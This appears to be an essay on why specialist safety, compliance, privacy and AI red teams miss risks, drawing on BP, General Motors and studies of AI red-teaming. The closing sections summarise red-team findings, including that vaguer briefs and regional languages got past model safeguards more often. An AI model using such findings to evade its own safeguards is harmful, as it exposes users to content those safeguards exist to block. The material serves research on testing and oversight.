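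In 2004, three senior process safety engineers at BP, including the process safety manager at Texas City, published an article on the lessons of three accidents at the company's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland. They wrote that traditional measures such as days away from work were a poor guide to process safety, and they recommended separate indicators for major hazards. BP's leaders had not put these lessons into practice when the Texas City refinery exploded in 2005.

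Texas City was only partly a blind spot, because workers, auditors and process safety staff recognized that a disaster was possible, and their findings reached executives in London. BP had cut fixed spending at its refineries by 25 percent after taking over the site in 1999, and in 2004 it asked for another 25 percent cut. The main failure was that managers didn't act on the findings. The injury rate probably made inaction easier, because an executive who had read a worrying audit could still believe that safety was improving.

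### Does Texas City count against specialist teams?

BP's process safety specialists were among the people who saw the danger, but management decided what the refineries had to report and which results earned a bonus. The case therefore counts against safety officers less than people might expect.

Before its 1999 merger with BP, Amoco owned the refinery and had a large central safety organization with a process safety group that reported to a senior vice president. BP dismantled the organization and spread the process safety staff across the company. The Baker panel concluded that this left "a number of weak process safety voices" that could not influence strategy. Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial disasters, blames the explosion on this decentralization.

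Texas City shows a danger of calling several different jobs "safety". From 2002 to 2005, BP's managers tried to improve safety at the refinery, and mostly worked on slips, trips, falls and vehicle accidents. An executive who asked whether safety was improving would have been told that it was, and this would have been true of the risks BP was counting. A safety department could cause the same misunderstanding if most of its staff worked on falls and everyone else assumed that it was also preventing explosions. Dividing the work among more teams would not help unless one of them was responsible for preventing explosions and had enough authority to do it.

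### The same pattern at Macondo

On April 20, 2010, the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out under the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, and 11 people died. BP owned the well, and a contractor, Transocean, ran the rig. The Chemical Safety Board presented its early findings in July 2012, and one of its investigators spoke of an "eerie resemblance" to Texas City, Insurance Journal reported. On the day of the blowout, company officials had flown to the rig, partly to praise the crew for having no injuries that led to lost work time.

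BP and Transocean had a document that was supposed to reconcile their safety rules, but it covered only six issues, all of them about personal safety, such as the height at which workers need fall protection. It didn't mention losing control of the well. Transocean paid senior managers bonuses for safety performance even after the disaster, based on its own safety scoring system. The federal agency that regulated offshore drilling had given the two companies 15 safety awards, using criteria that focused on personal safety.

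Transocean's 2004 assessment of the rig's major accident hazards is more troubling than any of this. Almost all of its 27 recommendations were about personal safety, and none dealt with a blowout or with gas entering the riser, the pipe between the well and the rig. So the people who wrote it either did not recognize the most important danger or thought the existing protections were good enough. The Board's findings, as Insurance Journal describes them, leave unclear whether safety specialists or drilling staff wrote the assessment, and it would count against a specialist function only if specialists did.

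The same pattern appeared at Macondo, with a second company and a second regulator, which makes it harder to dismiss Texas City as one badly run refinery. But as with Challenger, investigators studied both sites because a disaster had happened there, so we can't use them to estimate how much a focus on injuries raises the chance of a disaster.

Companies still use the injury rate widely, though with less confidence. *EHS Survey Reveals Current Safety Metrics Need Improvement* (Johnson, 2025) reports that 61 percent of surveyed safety leaders called their current metrics only partially useful. According to *Health and safety reporting in New Zealand* (Barton, 2025), a New Zealand forum of more than 400 chief executives compared its members' injury rates for over a decade before pausing the project in early 2024. Rae and Provan argue on their podcast, The Safety of Work, that companies keep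 using injury rates because of what they symbolize, even though they don't work as objective measures. They also suggest that much safety activity helps people deal with fear and uncertainty. If so, a company that drops the injury rate could soon adopt another measure that is just as comforting.

### Do safety officers make workplaces safer?

There is some evidence that they do, but it is thin. The main review is Borys (2014), *The Value Proposition for the Occupational Health and Safety Professional*. An international network of safety associations commissioned it to find evidence that their members are worth employing, which makes its finding that there isn't much quite believable. Borys retrieved 58 articles and rated only two as strong evidence. He rated 34 as weak evidence or expert opinion, and acknowledged that even the best fell well short of the usual standards for a systematic review.

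Both strong studies covered construction. In the first, Cameron, Hare and Duff surveyed 101 British companies that employed 660 safety professionals. Companies with an in-house safety professional had an accident rate 60 percent lower than those that used only outside consultants. The rate was also 60 percent lower at companies that gave their safety professionals management authority than at those that only let them advise. The second, by Rebbitt, linked in-house safety professionals to fewer deaths.

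These differences are large, but a company that pays for its own safety officer may also buy better scaffolding and turn down reckless jobs. The British study compared two kinds of specialist, so it can't show what would happen if a company had none and left safety to its site managers. Cameron and colleagues found that accident rates were also lower where line managers were highly trained, which suggests that companies do well to invest in both specialists and manager training. But Provan and colleagues, citing a later work by Borys, wrote in 2020 that there was no compelling evidence that safety professionals improve outcomes.

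*Who should manage worker safety to reduce occupational accidents?* (Wiengarten, Durach and colleagues, 2025) compares safety specialists with other people who might do the job, using two large European workplace surveys from 2014 and 2019. Workplaces where the owner managed safety had more accidents, even after the researchers allowed for size. An employee representative was the better choice in smaller workplaces, and a dedicated safety officer was better in larger ones. One possible reason is that a representative in a small workshop can see nearly all of the work, while nobody can in a large plant, so someone has to combine what different people see.

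An officer's reporting line may also matter. The Safety and Health Innovation Network cites a study of American construction projects in which accident rates were higher, on average, when the safety officer reported to the site manager rather than to a senior safety manager or head office. But the review also notes that an officer outside the site's chain of command may be further from the work and absent when people make decisions.

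All these results are about accidents or deaths. Borys found almost nothing on whether safety professionals reduce disease, which he called "a glaring omission," and little on dangerous industries other than construction. Evidence on disease is scarce partly because of what companies count. A fall from a ladder goes into the records the same day, under the employer's name. A stonemason who breathes in silica dust may not fall ill for ten or twenty years, and may have had five employers by then. A safety officer who prevented falls but ignored the dust would look successful in either of the strong studies.

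Explosions are hard to study because they are rare. Suppose one plant in a thousand has a major explosion each year, and good safety officers would halve that risk. A researcher who followed 100 plants for ten years would expect one explosion without the officers and half of one with them, and could not distinguish that difference from luck. Research on safety officers therefore has the same gap as BP's safety reports. It can show whether specialists reduce common injuries, but it provides very little evidence about whether specialists at a refinery or an AI company would notice a rare disaster in time.

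## Do compliance and privacy departments narrow the risks a company sees?

Companies set up compliance departments to keep themselves within the law, and privacy departments to look after the personal information they collect. A safety officer on a building site can start from a hazard, such as a saw with no guard, but a compliance officer usually starts from a law. Both departments spend much of their time replacing the question of whether something could hurt someone with the narrower question of whether it meets a rule.

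Compliance and privacy departments have good reasons to ask closed questions, such as whether users consented, instead of open ones, such as how a product could hurt someone. Different people will mostly give the same answer to a closed question, and the company can show that answer to a regulator. Nobody can ever finish answering the open question. But suppose a company designs an app that shares people's locations with their friends, and the rule is that users must consent. The privacy department approves the app because it has a consent screen, without reviewing whether a violent ex-husband could use it to find a woman who has moved away from him. If the engineers assume that the privacy department has dealt with privacy, nobody may consider that risk.

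### From a law to a procedure

The sociologist Lauren Edelman worked out how this happens by studying civil rights in American workplaces. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin, but Congress did not clearly define discrimination. Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, a podcast episode on an article Edelman published in 1992, explains that employers therefore had to decide for themselves what discrimination meant and how to measure their compliance.

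Employers responded to anti-discrimination law with things they could point to, such as written policies, equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures. Lawyers and personnel managers spread these among employers, presenting them as what the law required. Managers then ran the procedures to serve their own priorities, such as keeping the peace, so a complaint about racism could end with a talk about getting along with colleagues. Judges eventually accepted the procedures as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law. In *Working Law* (2016), Edelman called this loop legal endogeneity, because the organizations that a law is supposed to govern end up shaping what it means.

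Symbolic compliance means that a company has the policies and offices but treats people much as before. It can produce blind spots because it doesn't require bad faith. A manager who sincerely believes that the grievance procedure is what the law demands will see few grievances and conclude that the company has little discrimination. Employees who distrust the procedure don't use it, so the number stays low. BP's executives were similarly reassured by their injury rate.

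*Let's Talk* (2019), a review that applies Edelman's book to financial regulation, names three conditions that favor symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, no clear measure of the outcome, and intermediaries who interpret the law for companies. If that is right, compliance work should narrow attention more in fields where these conditions hold. A food-safety office can check the temperature of cooked chicken, but privacy has no comparable measure. In *Encoding Privacy*, Grover cites the law professor Ari Waldman's argument that privacy laws in Europe and California fall short of their promises because symbols of compliance replace protection.

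### What privacy officers said, and what engineers said

Two interview studies describe privacy departments very differently. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers in the United States whom their peers had identified as industry leaders, and published the results in 2011 as *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*. They extended the work to Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom for a 2015 book, *Privacy on the Ground*. They told the law professor Daniel Solove that they had done more than 100 interviews in total, including some with regulators and with engineers at the same companies.

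The American officers treated the law as a minimum and asked what customers would expect the company to do with their information, including in situations that no law yet covered. One described the job as "thinking around corners." Their approach was a large change from 1994, when a study of seven American companies found that managers hardly considered privacy when making decisions about technology.

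In *Operationalizing Privacy*, written for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Bamberger and Mulligan also report that the most effective privacy officers answered to senior management or the board and had wide freedom to define what privacy required. These officers kept a small core staff and relied on a looser network of employees inside the business units, who could raise problems while a product was still in development. In the terms used here, this is a hybrid model with a strong center.

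Privacy staff at French and Spanish companies checked boxes and were generally more isolated than their counterparts in the United States and Germany, although France and Spain shared a European legal framework with Germany. *Privacy in Europe* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2013) describes a "compliance mentality" in Spain that frustrated efforts to build privacy into the rest of the company. Privacy departments therefore did not narrow every company's view of risk, but they seem to have done so where they were weak and stood apart from the business.

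Waldman wanted to know whether the officers' broad view of privacy had reached the people who design products. Over 16 months in 2016 and 2017, he interviewed nearly 80 technologists, from companies as large as Google and Facebook to start-ups, and 14 lawyers at private firms. *Designing Without Privacy* (Waldman 2018) draws on the interviews with technologists who had worked in high tech.

Most of the engineers had a much narrower idea of privacy than the officers did. Some thought it meant giving users notice of what would happen to their data. Nine explicitly equated it with encryption, and others described it as keeping hackers out. Eleven remembered hearing about privacy only when they joined the company, in one case during a five-minute talk. Several had never met anyone from a privacy department. When a privacy question came up during design, engineers mostly settled it themselves,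 by intuition.

Google set up a privacy team in 2010, after several privacy failures, and was supposed to have privacy staff working with its designers. Former employees told Waldman that the team focused on security and reviewed products at the end of the design process, when the legal and marketing departments also reviewed them. One recalled a manager saying, "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead."

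An early version of Pokémon Go shows what such a review can miss. Players who signed in through Google gave the game full access to their Google accounts, including their email, without seeing the usual permission screen. The developers called this a mistake. An engineer who thinks of privacy as encryption might see nothing wrong, since nobody had hacked anything.

Many of the lawyers could spot subtle issues, such as a shop linking its loyalty program to cameras that recognize customers' faces. But they waited for clients to come to them and rarely spoke to engineers. "Unless someone raises the issue to me, there's nothing I can do," one partner said. This is close to a textbook blind spot, because the engineers who saw the design often didn't recognize risks that the lawyers could have recognized if they had seen it.

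### Why the two studies disagree

The researchers interviewed people in different jobs. A chief privacy officer can accurately describe a policy she wrote, even if an engineer at the same company has truly never heard of it. Bamberger and Mulligan also chose officers with the best reputations, so their results show what a good privacy department can do rather than what a typical one does. Waldman found about a third of his interviewees through other interviewees, which tends to produce a sample of similar people, and he says that his sample does not represent all designers.

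Both groups may also have been mistaken. Officers have a reason to describe their own work generously. Engineers forget training sessions and may not know that the privacy department shaped the tools and default settings they use. Neither study counted privacy problems that companies had missed, so we are comparing only what people believed about privacy and how they said they worked.

The studies' findings differ less than their conclusions do. Waldman also found that separate departments worked badly and mixed teams worked better. At a large financial services firm, engineers designed products with a risk and security representative, a product manager and a colleague from finance. The finance colleague explained how people like him used the product at their crowded desks, and the team changed the design. He was there to represent users rather than to protect privacy, but Waldman thinks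 a privacy specialist could raise problems in the same way. Staff at companies that had been through strict regulatory orders could describe more specific ways of building privacy into their work.

Joining the team, however, means giving up some independence. In Mulligan and Bamberger's *The Modern Privacy Function*, privacy officers at US federal agencies say they had to be present when a project began to assess it properly, and, as one put it, "you can't get in the tent if you are totally independent." Mulligan and Bamberger conclude that a company needs someone to argue for privacy among its leaders as well as trusted insiders who do the daily work, and that a law requiring a chief privacy officer is unlikely to produce this by itself.

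Bloomberg Law's *Data Privacy Leaders Confront Identity Crisis as AI Takes Hold* (2025) reports that chief privacy officer jobs are disappearing at some large companies, including Google, and expanding to include AI duties at others. An officer with both duties may notice problems that fall between privacy and AI, but will have less time for each. Employers also reportedly want privacy leaders who are more willing to take risks.

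### General Motors and the word "convenience"

In 2014 General Motors recalled about 2.6 million older small cars, including the Chevrolet Cobalt, because of a faulty ignition switch. The key turned so easily that a driver's knee or a heavy key ring could knock it out of the "run" position, which stopped the engine, cut the power assistance to the steering and brakes, and disabled the airbags. GM had taken 11 years to act. It counted 13 deaths at the time of the recall, but its compensation fund later accepted claims for 124.

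GM's board and its chief executive, Mary Barra, hired the lawyer Anton Valukas to find out what had gone wrong. His team conducted more than 350 interviews and reviewed more than 41 million documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM's fatal ignition switch flaws*. The team found that different people had known different parts of the explanation.

| Who | What they knew |
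|---|---|
| The engineer responsible for the switch | It turned more easily than GM's specification allowed, and he had approved a new one for later cars |
| Engineers who dealt with complaints | Some cars stalled while people were driving them |
| GM's liability defense team | Airbags had failed in Cobalt crashes |
| Delphi, the switch supplier | When the switch had changed |
| A Wisconsin crash investigator | The switch had slipped before a fatal crash and disabled the airbags |

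The GM engineers who knew about the stalling saw it as a matter of "customer convenience." As a result, the fault got far less attention inside the company, according to Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence*. A carmaker has to recall cars with a safety defect, but it can put off fixing an inconvenience until the repair is cheap enough.

GM had designed its airbags not to go off in parked cars, so a car whose switch slipped on the highway would lose its airbags too. The staff who looked into the stalling didn't realize this. If they had, they would probably have called the stalling a safety problem. But because they had wrongly labeled it a convenience problem, they had little reason to ask about airbags.

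*Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company Regarding Ignition Switch* (Valukas, 2014) describes a GM committee called VAPIR, which brought together engineers from across the vehicle to recognize when a problem in one system affected another. These engineers did not connect the ignition switch problem to the airbags either.

Two outsiders made the connection. The Wisconsin investigator, Young, searched public complaints to the government and found five about Cobalt engines that had stalled on the road. In three of them, the driver's leg had touched the ignition or the key chain. He also found a bulletin about the switch that GM had sent to its dealers, and worked out the rest. A team from Indiana University reached the same conclusion in 2007. According to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014), GM had an electronic copy of Young's report in its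 files in 2007, but no engineer investigating the switches reported seeing it until 2014.

Young had fewer documents than GM and probably knew less about cars than its engineers. But he started by asking why these people had crashed and why the airbags had not saved them, while GM's specialists had narrower tasks. Insurance Journal's *GM Report Uncovers 11 Years of Mishandling Ignition Switch* (2014) recounts that the product safety team drove around a company parking lot to try to reproduce the problems drivers had reported, and that lawyers failed to heed warnings that the company could owe punitive damages. Investigators puzzled over why the later cars didn't stall, but never compared the old switch with the new one.

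At GM, the stalling complaints went to line engineers, the crashes went to lawyers, and no department was responsible for checking whether the two were related. A single owner with access to both sets of files might have worked that out in a week, so the case doesn't show that a central safety team is a bad idea. GM's mistake was to let people sort problems into "safety" and "convenience" before anyone had all the facts, which can happen under any way of organizing safety work.

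How much GM failed to see is also disputed. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, wrote to Valukas that his report left out documents in which GM's top managers treated stalling as a safety defect, and it called the report a corporate defense against criminal charges. The criticism deserves some weight, because Valukas was chairman of a law firm that already worked for GM. GM also admitted in a 2015 agreement with federal prosecutors that it had concealed the defect from regulators, starting in 2012. The years before that look like a blind spot, at least among the engineers who handled the complaints.

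*Complex Compliance Investigations* (Martinez, 2020) has two main cases, GM and the fraudulent accounts at the bank Wells Fargo. Both companies had compliance programs. The law professor Veronica Root Martinez argues that people who want to improve such programs worry too much about structure and too little about process, meaning the routines staff use to share information and analyze it together. When each unit investigates its own complaints and keeps its own files, every incident can look minor. She wants better routines to catch what the compliance program misses or mishandles. In the Business Scholarship Podcast episode *Veronica Root Martinez on the Compliance Process*, she adds that companies have concentrated on preventing and detecting violations and neglected investigating and fixing them.

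GM's committee supports Martinez's point, since it had the right people on it and still failed. A simple routine might have helped. If GM had required anyone investigating an airbag failure to search the complaints, dealer bulletins and outside crash reports for the same model, an employee would have repeated Young's search. But Martinez, like the investigators of Texas City and Macondo, reasons from cases that ended badly.

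### What happens when companies put someone in charge?

The interviews and the GM case show how specialists can miss things, but not whether companies do better without specialists. A few statistical studies have compared companies that gave a specialist more responsibility with companies that didn't, and mostly found that the first group did better.

In the most careful of these studies, *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2012), Ellul and Yerramilli built an index of how strong and independent the risk management function was at American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. The index includes factors such as how senior the chief risk officer is and how much the officer earns compared with the chief executive. For an early version of the study, which covered the 74 largest listed companies, the two researchers collected the data by hand.

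Companies that scored higher before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans, better returns, and lower tail risk (the danger of very large losses) during the crisis. From 1995 to 2010, companies with a higher score in one year also tended to have lower tail risk afterwards.

A cautious bank might both hire a powerful risk officer and make cautious loans. To address this, Ellul and Yerramilli compared each company with itself over time, which rules out fixed differences between companies as an explanation. They also allowed for the possibility that past risk had affected the strength of the controls. Some of the result could still be due to a new, more careful chief executive who strengthened the risk office and cut back on mortgages at about the same time.

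Even if the effect is real, it may have little to do with noticing risks. Ellul and Yerramilli measured the risk officer's standing as well as whether the bank had one, and a well-paid, senior officer can refuse a loan that everyone already knows is dangerous. The British construction study similarly found fewer accidents where safety professionals had management authority.

Workplace diversity provides a test closer to Edelman's subject. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses*, Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) used federal workforce data on 708 private-sector workplaces from 1971 to 2002 to compare three approaches: making someone responsible for diversity, trying to reduce managers' bias through training and feedback, and reducing the isolation of women and minority workers through networks and mentoring. Making someone responsible led to the broadest increases in the share of managers who were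 white women, black women or black men. Training and feedback had the least effect. Employers that had made someone responsible also got better results from their other programs.

So a company can get past symbolic compliance, and making someone responsible seems to help. But responsibility took several forms in this study, including full-time diversity staff and committees of managers from different departments, who could take ideas back to their own units. The result supports assigning responsibility more clearly than it supports creating a separate department. Employers that assigned responsibility may also have already been more committed to diversity. And diversity among managers is easy to count, so whoever was responsible could tell whether a program was working, while a team looking for a danger that has not yet caused harm gets no such feedback.

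In *Chief sustainability officers and corporate social (Ir)responsibility*, Fu, Tang and Chen (2020) studied S&P 500 companies from 2005 to 2014. They argued that a sustainability officer draws managers' attention to the company's effects on society, and more to the harmful effects than to the good ones. The data largely supported this, and the pattern was stronger in industries with a poor reputation and in companies whose boards had a sustainability committee. If this explanation is right, a specialist can widen what executives see and point them toward problems in particular. But the study inferred attention from how companies behaved and did not observe what anyone noticed.

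Peters, Sanchez and Romi (2018), in *The Influence of Corporate Sustainability Officers on Performance*, also studied what followed when companies created such a post, but concluded that it may be more symbolic than substantive. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Catch Up with the Good and Stay Away from the Bad*, explain the appointments by competitors' behavior, because chief executives start to take notice when rivals improve their social record. A chief executive who hires a sustainability officer for that reason might have improved the company's conduct anyway.

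## What do red teams miss?

A compliance officer checks whether a product meets a rule, while a red team has the more open task of finding how it could fail if someone pushed it. The US military coined the name for war games in which some of its own forces played the enemy, which during the Cold War was the Soviet Union. Cybersecurity specialists took up the practice, and AI companies now use the term for many kinds of deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. A red team ought to have fewer blind spots than any other specialist team, because its whole job is to find what everyone else overlooked.

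Before a red team runs any tests, other people's decisions have already limited what it can find. Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot that helps teenagers with homework. A manager writes a brief asking whether students could get it to produce sexual content or instructions for making weapons. She recruits four security engineers, gives them two weeks, and defines a finding as any single reply that breaks the company's content rules. Their report goes to the product director, who has already announced the launch date.

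Even if the engineers do all this very well, they probably won't discover that the chatbot, over two months of friendly conversation, encourages an anxious girl to stop seeing her friends. That harm is outside the brief and takes longer to develop than the test lasts. No single reply breaks a rule, and none of the engineers has ever worked with teenagers.

### How loosely do companies use the term?

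*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises, most of them at AI companies, and 104 research papers. It found no agreement on what red teaming is for, who should do it or what should happen afterwards. Some testers looked for specific threats to national security, while others looked for anything "harmful." Crowdworkers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, but in two cases red teaming lasted six or seven months before release.

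In an Anthropic exercise, researchers gave crowdworkers a broad instruction to "make the AI behave badly." Workers who were short of time kept returning to harms that were easy to produce, so harder ones may have gone untested. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reports that some workers reused one template with small changes because they earned more by finishing more tasks. The researchers labeled about 3 percent of the attempts by type of harm. Discrimination, hate speech and violence were among the five most common types, and self-harm, child abuse and terrorism were less common. This may reflect what was quick to try as much as what the model was likely to do.

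Feffer and colleagues could study only what companies had made public, and the companies may do more in private. Their study also gives a strong argument for red teaming, which in all six cases revealed harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

### Does the wording of the brief matter?

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, tested this with AI models in place of human testers. They took five real briefs that companies, a university and a government institute had written for people, and had a model rewrite each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. An AI attacker then produced 100 attacks from each of the 45 resulting briefs and tried every attack on five target models, making 22,500 attempts. Another model judged the 20,812 usable replies. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

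| Harm in the brief | Broad category | Narrower category | One specific harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical harm | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological harm | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

Being specific helped only with psychological harm. With physical harm, naming a severe danger seems to have triggered the most heavily guarded model's safeguards, while vaguer requests sometimes got past them. Briefs that included examples of the target behavior succeeded more often (21.7 percent, against 14.4 percent without them), and briefs that formally defined the harm succeeded less often (15.1 percent, against 18.7 percent). The last two results are weaker because the examples and definitions came with the five original briefs, which also differed in other ways.

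The researchers call coverage "largely a design decision, not a discovery." They estimate that a typical change in the kind of harm changed the odds that an attack succeeded by a factor of about 1.24, almost as much as a typical change of target model (1.31). The first change would raise a 17 percent success rate to about 20 percent, and the second would raise the same 17 percent to about 21.

This probably overstates how much the brief matters, since models may resist some harms better than others however the request is worded. A success rate also leaves out the kinds of harm that nobody tried, and testers who never look for a harm can't show that it is absent. Human testers might also stray from their brief more than an AI attacker does, which could be good.

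### Does it matter who does the testing?

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering more than 100 products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team's work spread beyond security. In one operation, the team repeatedly had an image generator draw bosses and secretaries to check for gender stereotypes. In others, they played users in distress, and they are writing guidelines for such tests with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. In another, they found a security hole in outdated video software, which a team that tested only the AI model would have missed.

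One red team argues that most AI safety research assumes a hostile user and overlooks how systems can harm ordinary people by accident. It thinks the same harmful reply is probably worse when the user wasn't looking for it. In several operations, the team also needed outside specialists to judge replies that neither it nor an AI model could evaluate. This is the team's own account, and it gives no count of the problems discovered only after a product's release.

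*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) is also by Microsoft employees, but it is an essay rather than an empirical study. Gillespie and colleagues point out that someone has to decide what counts as harm, and that AI companies rarely discuss how they decide. Social media companies first left such decisions to their own engineers and other employees, who often underestimated the harms that women and minorities faced, and AI companies could repeat the mistake. Before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI consulted more than 50 outside experts, but they came mainly from cybersecurity and from trust and safety, the field that deals with abuse on online platforms.

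Some evidence suggests that a tester's background matters. *STAR* (2024) reports that earlier research found that race, gender and region influence people's judgments of harmful content, and that most red teamers in prior studies were white, heterosexual and without disabilities. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who make or use collections of test prompts. All had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students. Nineteen worked on single exchanges, in which a tester sends one message and judges one reply.

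A test like that can't catch a harm that builds up over time. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) reports that a Character.AI chatbot giving therapy to simulated patients got high ratings from them but also had many bad outcomes. One clinician recognized the pattern from the start of their own career, when clients liked them but did poorly. A computer scientist reading the same numbers might have taken the high ratings as good news.

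Red teams can also miss failures in languages they don't test. Microsoft's red team tested a model in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, and found that safeguards trained only in English carried over surprisingly well. But in a Singapore exercise with ten languages and participants from nine countries, testers got past safeguards more often in regional languages than in English, according to the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026). A team that had tested only Microsoft's four languages could have wrongly concluded that language was a minor problem. *Going PLACES* (2026) adds that people in many countries mix languages within a sentence, which models often misread. It also reports that earlier projects restricted local testers to set topics or to English.

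None of this shows directly that testers with different backgrounds find different harms. To show that, researchers would have to give several groups the same model, brief and amount of time, and compare the harms they find. In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals tested several versions of ChatGPT on medical cases, and 20.1 percent of the 1,504 responses were inappropriate. But the paper's summary doesn't compare what the clinicians found with what the technical professionals found.

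In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng (2025) gave an automated tester different identities, such as a security expert or an ordinary user. In the best case, attack success rates rose by 144.1 percent over an existing automated method, though the typical gain was smaller. A language model pretending to be a nurse also may not notice what a real nurse would.

Recruiting more widely also has drawbacks. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) reports that people who tested models for stereotypes about their own group learned a lot about the risks, but that one described a psychological toll.

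### What happens to the findings?

For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. Eleven described testing that began after the software was built, and four described testing just before release. By then, fixing a serious problem is expensive. On the fifth day of one exercise, a boss hinted that the testers should let the blue team (the defenders) win, to avoid trouble later. In another, testers got into the systems behind a weather-prediction product, and their leaders ordered them to stop.

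In both cases the testers had noticed the problem, so neither was a blind spot. But a team that gets this reaction a few times may learn to look for smaller problems. Red teams were also often weaker than the people they were testing. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers.

Some testing was limited to lists of words. An outside expert received a government list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the model would repeat them. At a social media company, four testers divided up a list of keywords and discussed nothing beyond it. Such a team could report that it had covered its whole list without learning anything about other dangers. These practices may be largely due to Chinese regulation, and more than half of the interviewees had less than a year's experience, so other companies may do better.

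One interviewee also said that testers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for flaws along the same lines and become less creative. This is a drawback of moving safety staff closer to developers, as OpenAI did in July 2026.

All six exercises in Feffer and colleagues' 2024 review found problems, and none stopped a release. The companies may have fixed the problems first, but outsiders often couldn't tell whether the fixes were good enough. According to the review, conflicts of interest may keep internal testers from ever recommending that a release be blocked, while outside testers, who might recommend it, usually have no power to block it.

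### Does a critic have to mean it?

Red teamers attack a product because it is their job, whatever they think of it. The Catholic Church similarly appointed a devil's advocate to argue against candidates for sainthood. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has tested whether assigned dissent works as well as sincere dissent.

Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes one of the experiments. Each participant considered a compensation case and read arguments that seemed to come from three other people, though the researchers had written them in advance. Two of the three agreed with the participant that compensation should be low. The third either agreed too or argued for a high sum. Some participants believed this dissenter was sincere, while others knew the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The dissenter's arguments were the same for both groups.

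Participants then listed their thoughts. The researchers counted these thoughts, separating people's own ideas from paraphrases of what they had read. The devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more reasons for the view they already held, rather than to think more widely.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then measured the number and quality of the solutions people proposed. They used three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to agree with the assigned position, one known to disagree with it, and one whose real opinion nobody knew. Sincere dissenters did better than all three. So even critics who believed their argument were less effective when they presented it as an assignment. Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist, in *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that you can't really argue with someone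 who is pretending.

Other psychologists found something similar with 201 employees and managers, who are closer to the people in a real company. Groups of three whose members truly disagreed searched for information in a less one-sided way than groups that used a devil's advocate.

Assigned dissent still has some value. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than groups using dialectic inquiry, another formal method, but took longer. The dissent was assigned in both methods, so the experiment doesn't compare either with sincere disagreement.

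These results apply only partly to red teams. Nemeth measured how criticism affects the people who hear it, and her critics could offer only arguments. A red teamer can show the product director a transcript in which the chatbot explains how to make a weapon, and it doesn't matter whether she was sincere when she typed the question. Her sincerity matters more when the finding needs interpretation. If she says that the chatbot's friendliness will make lonely teenagers dependent on it, the director can dismiss the warning as something she is paid to say.

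The dissent report in OpenAI's 2026 training guidelines has the same weakness, because the company assigns someone to write it. The report may have more effect if the writer was already worried about the run or presents evidence that the training team didn't have.

Someone who sincerely believes a product is dangerous might also write a better brief, because they have usually thought about how it could cause harm and may suggest a test that a neutral manager wouldn't. None of these experiments tested that.

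### Which risks do corporate researchers study?

Red teaming is only part of a company's safety work, so other researchers might study the harms that testers skip. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities, and they classed 1,178 of them as work on safety and reliability. The companies increasingly concentrated on testing models and on alignment (training models to behave as intended), both of which happen mostly before release.

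Strauss and colleagues then searched all the titles and abstracts for words related to high-risk uses and harms after release. Only 4 percent of the corporate papers matched, compared with 6 percent of the university papers. The table shows four of their eight topics and divides credit for joint papers among the institutions.

| Topic | Corporate papers (of 1,527) | University papers (of 3,578) |
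|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and other behavioral risks | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| False statements and coding errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |

Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies "severely neglect" these risks, but the results seem more mixed. Compared with universities, companies devoted a smaller share of their papers to medicine and misinformation, about the same share to behavioral risks, and a larger share to accuracy. None of the behavioral papers from either group dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. University researchers work outside corporate safety teams, so the structure of those teams can't fully explain this gap.

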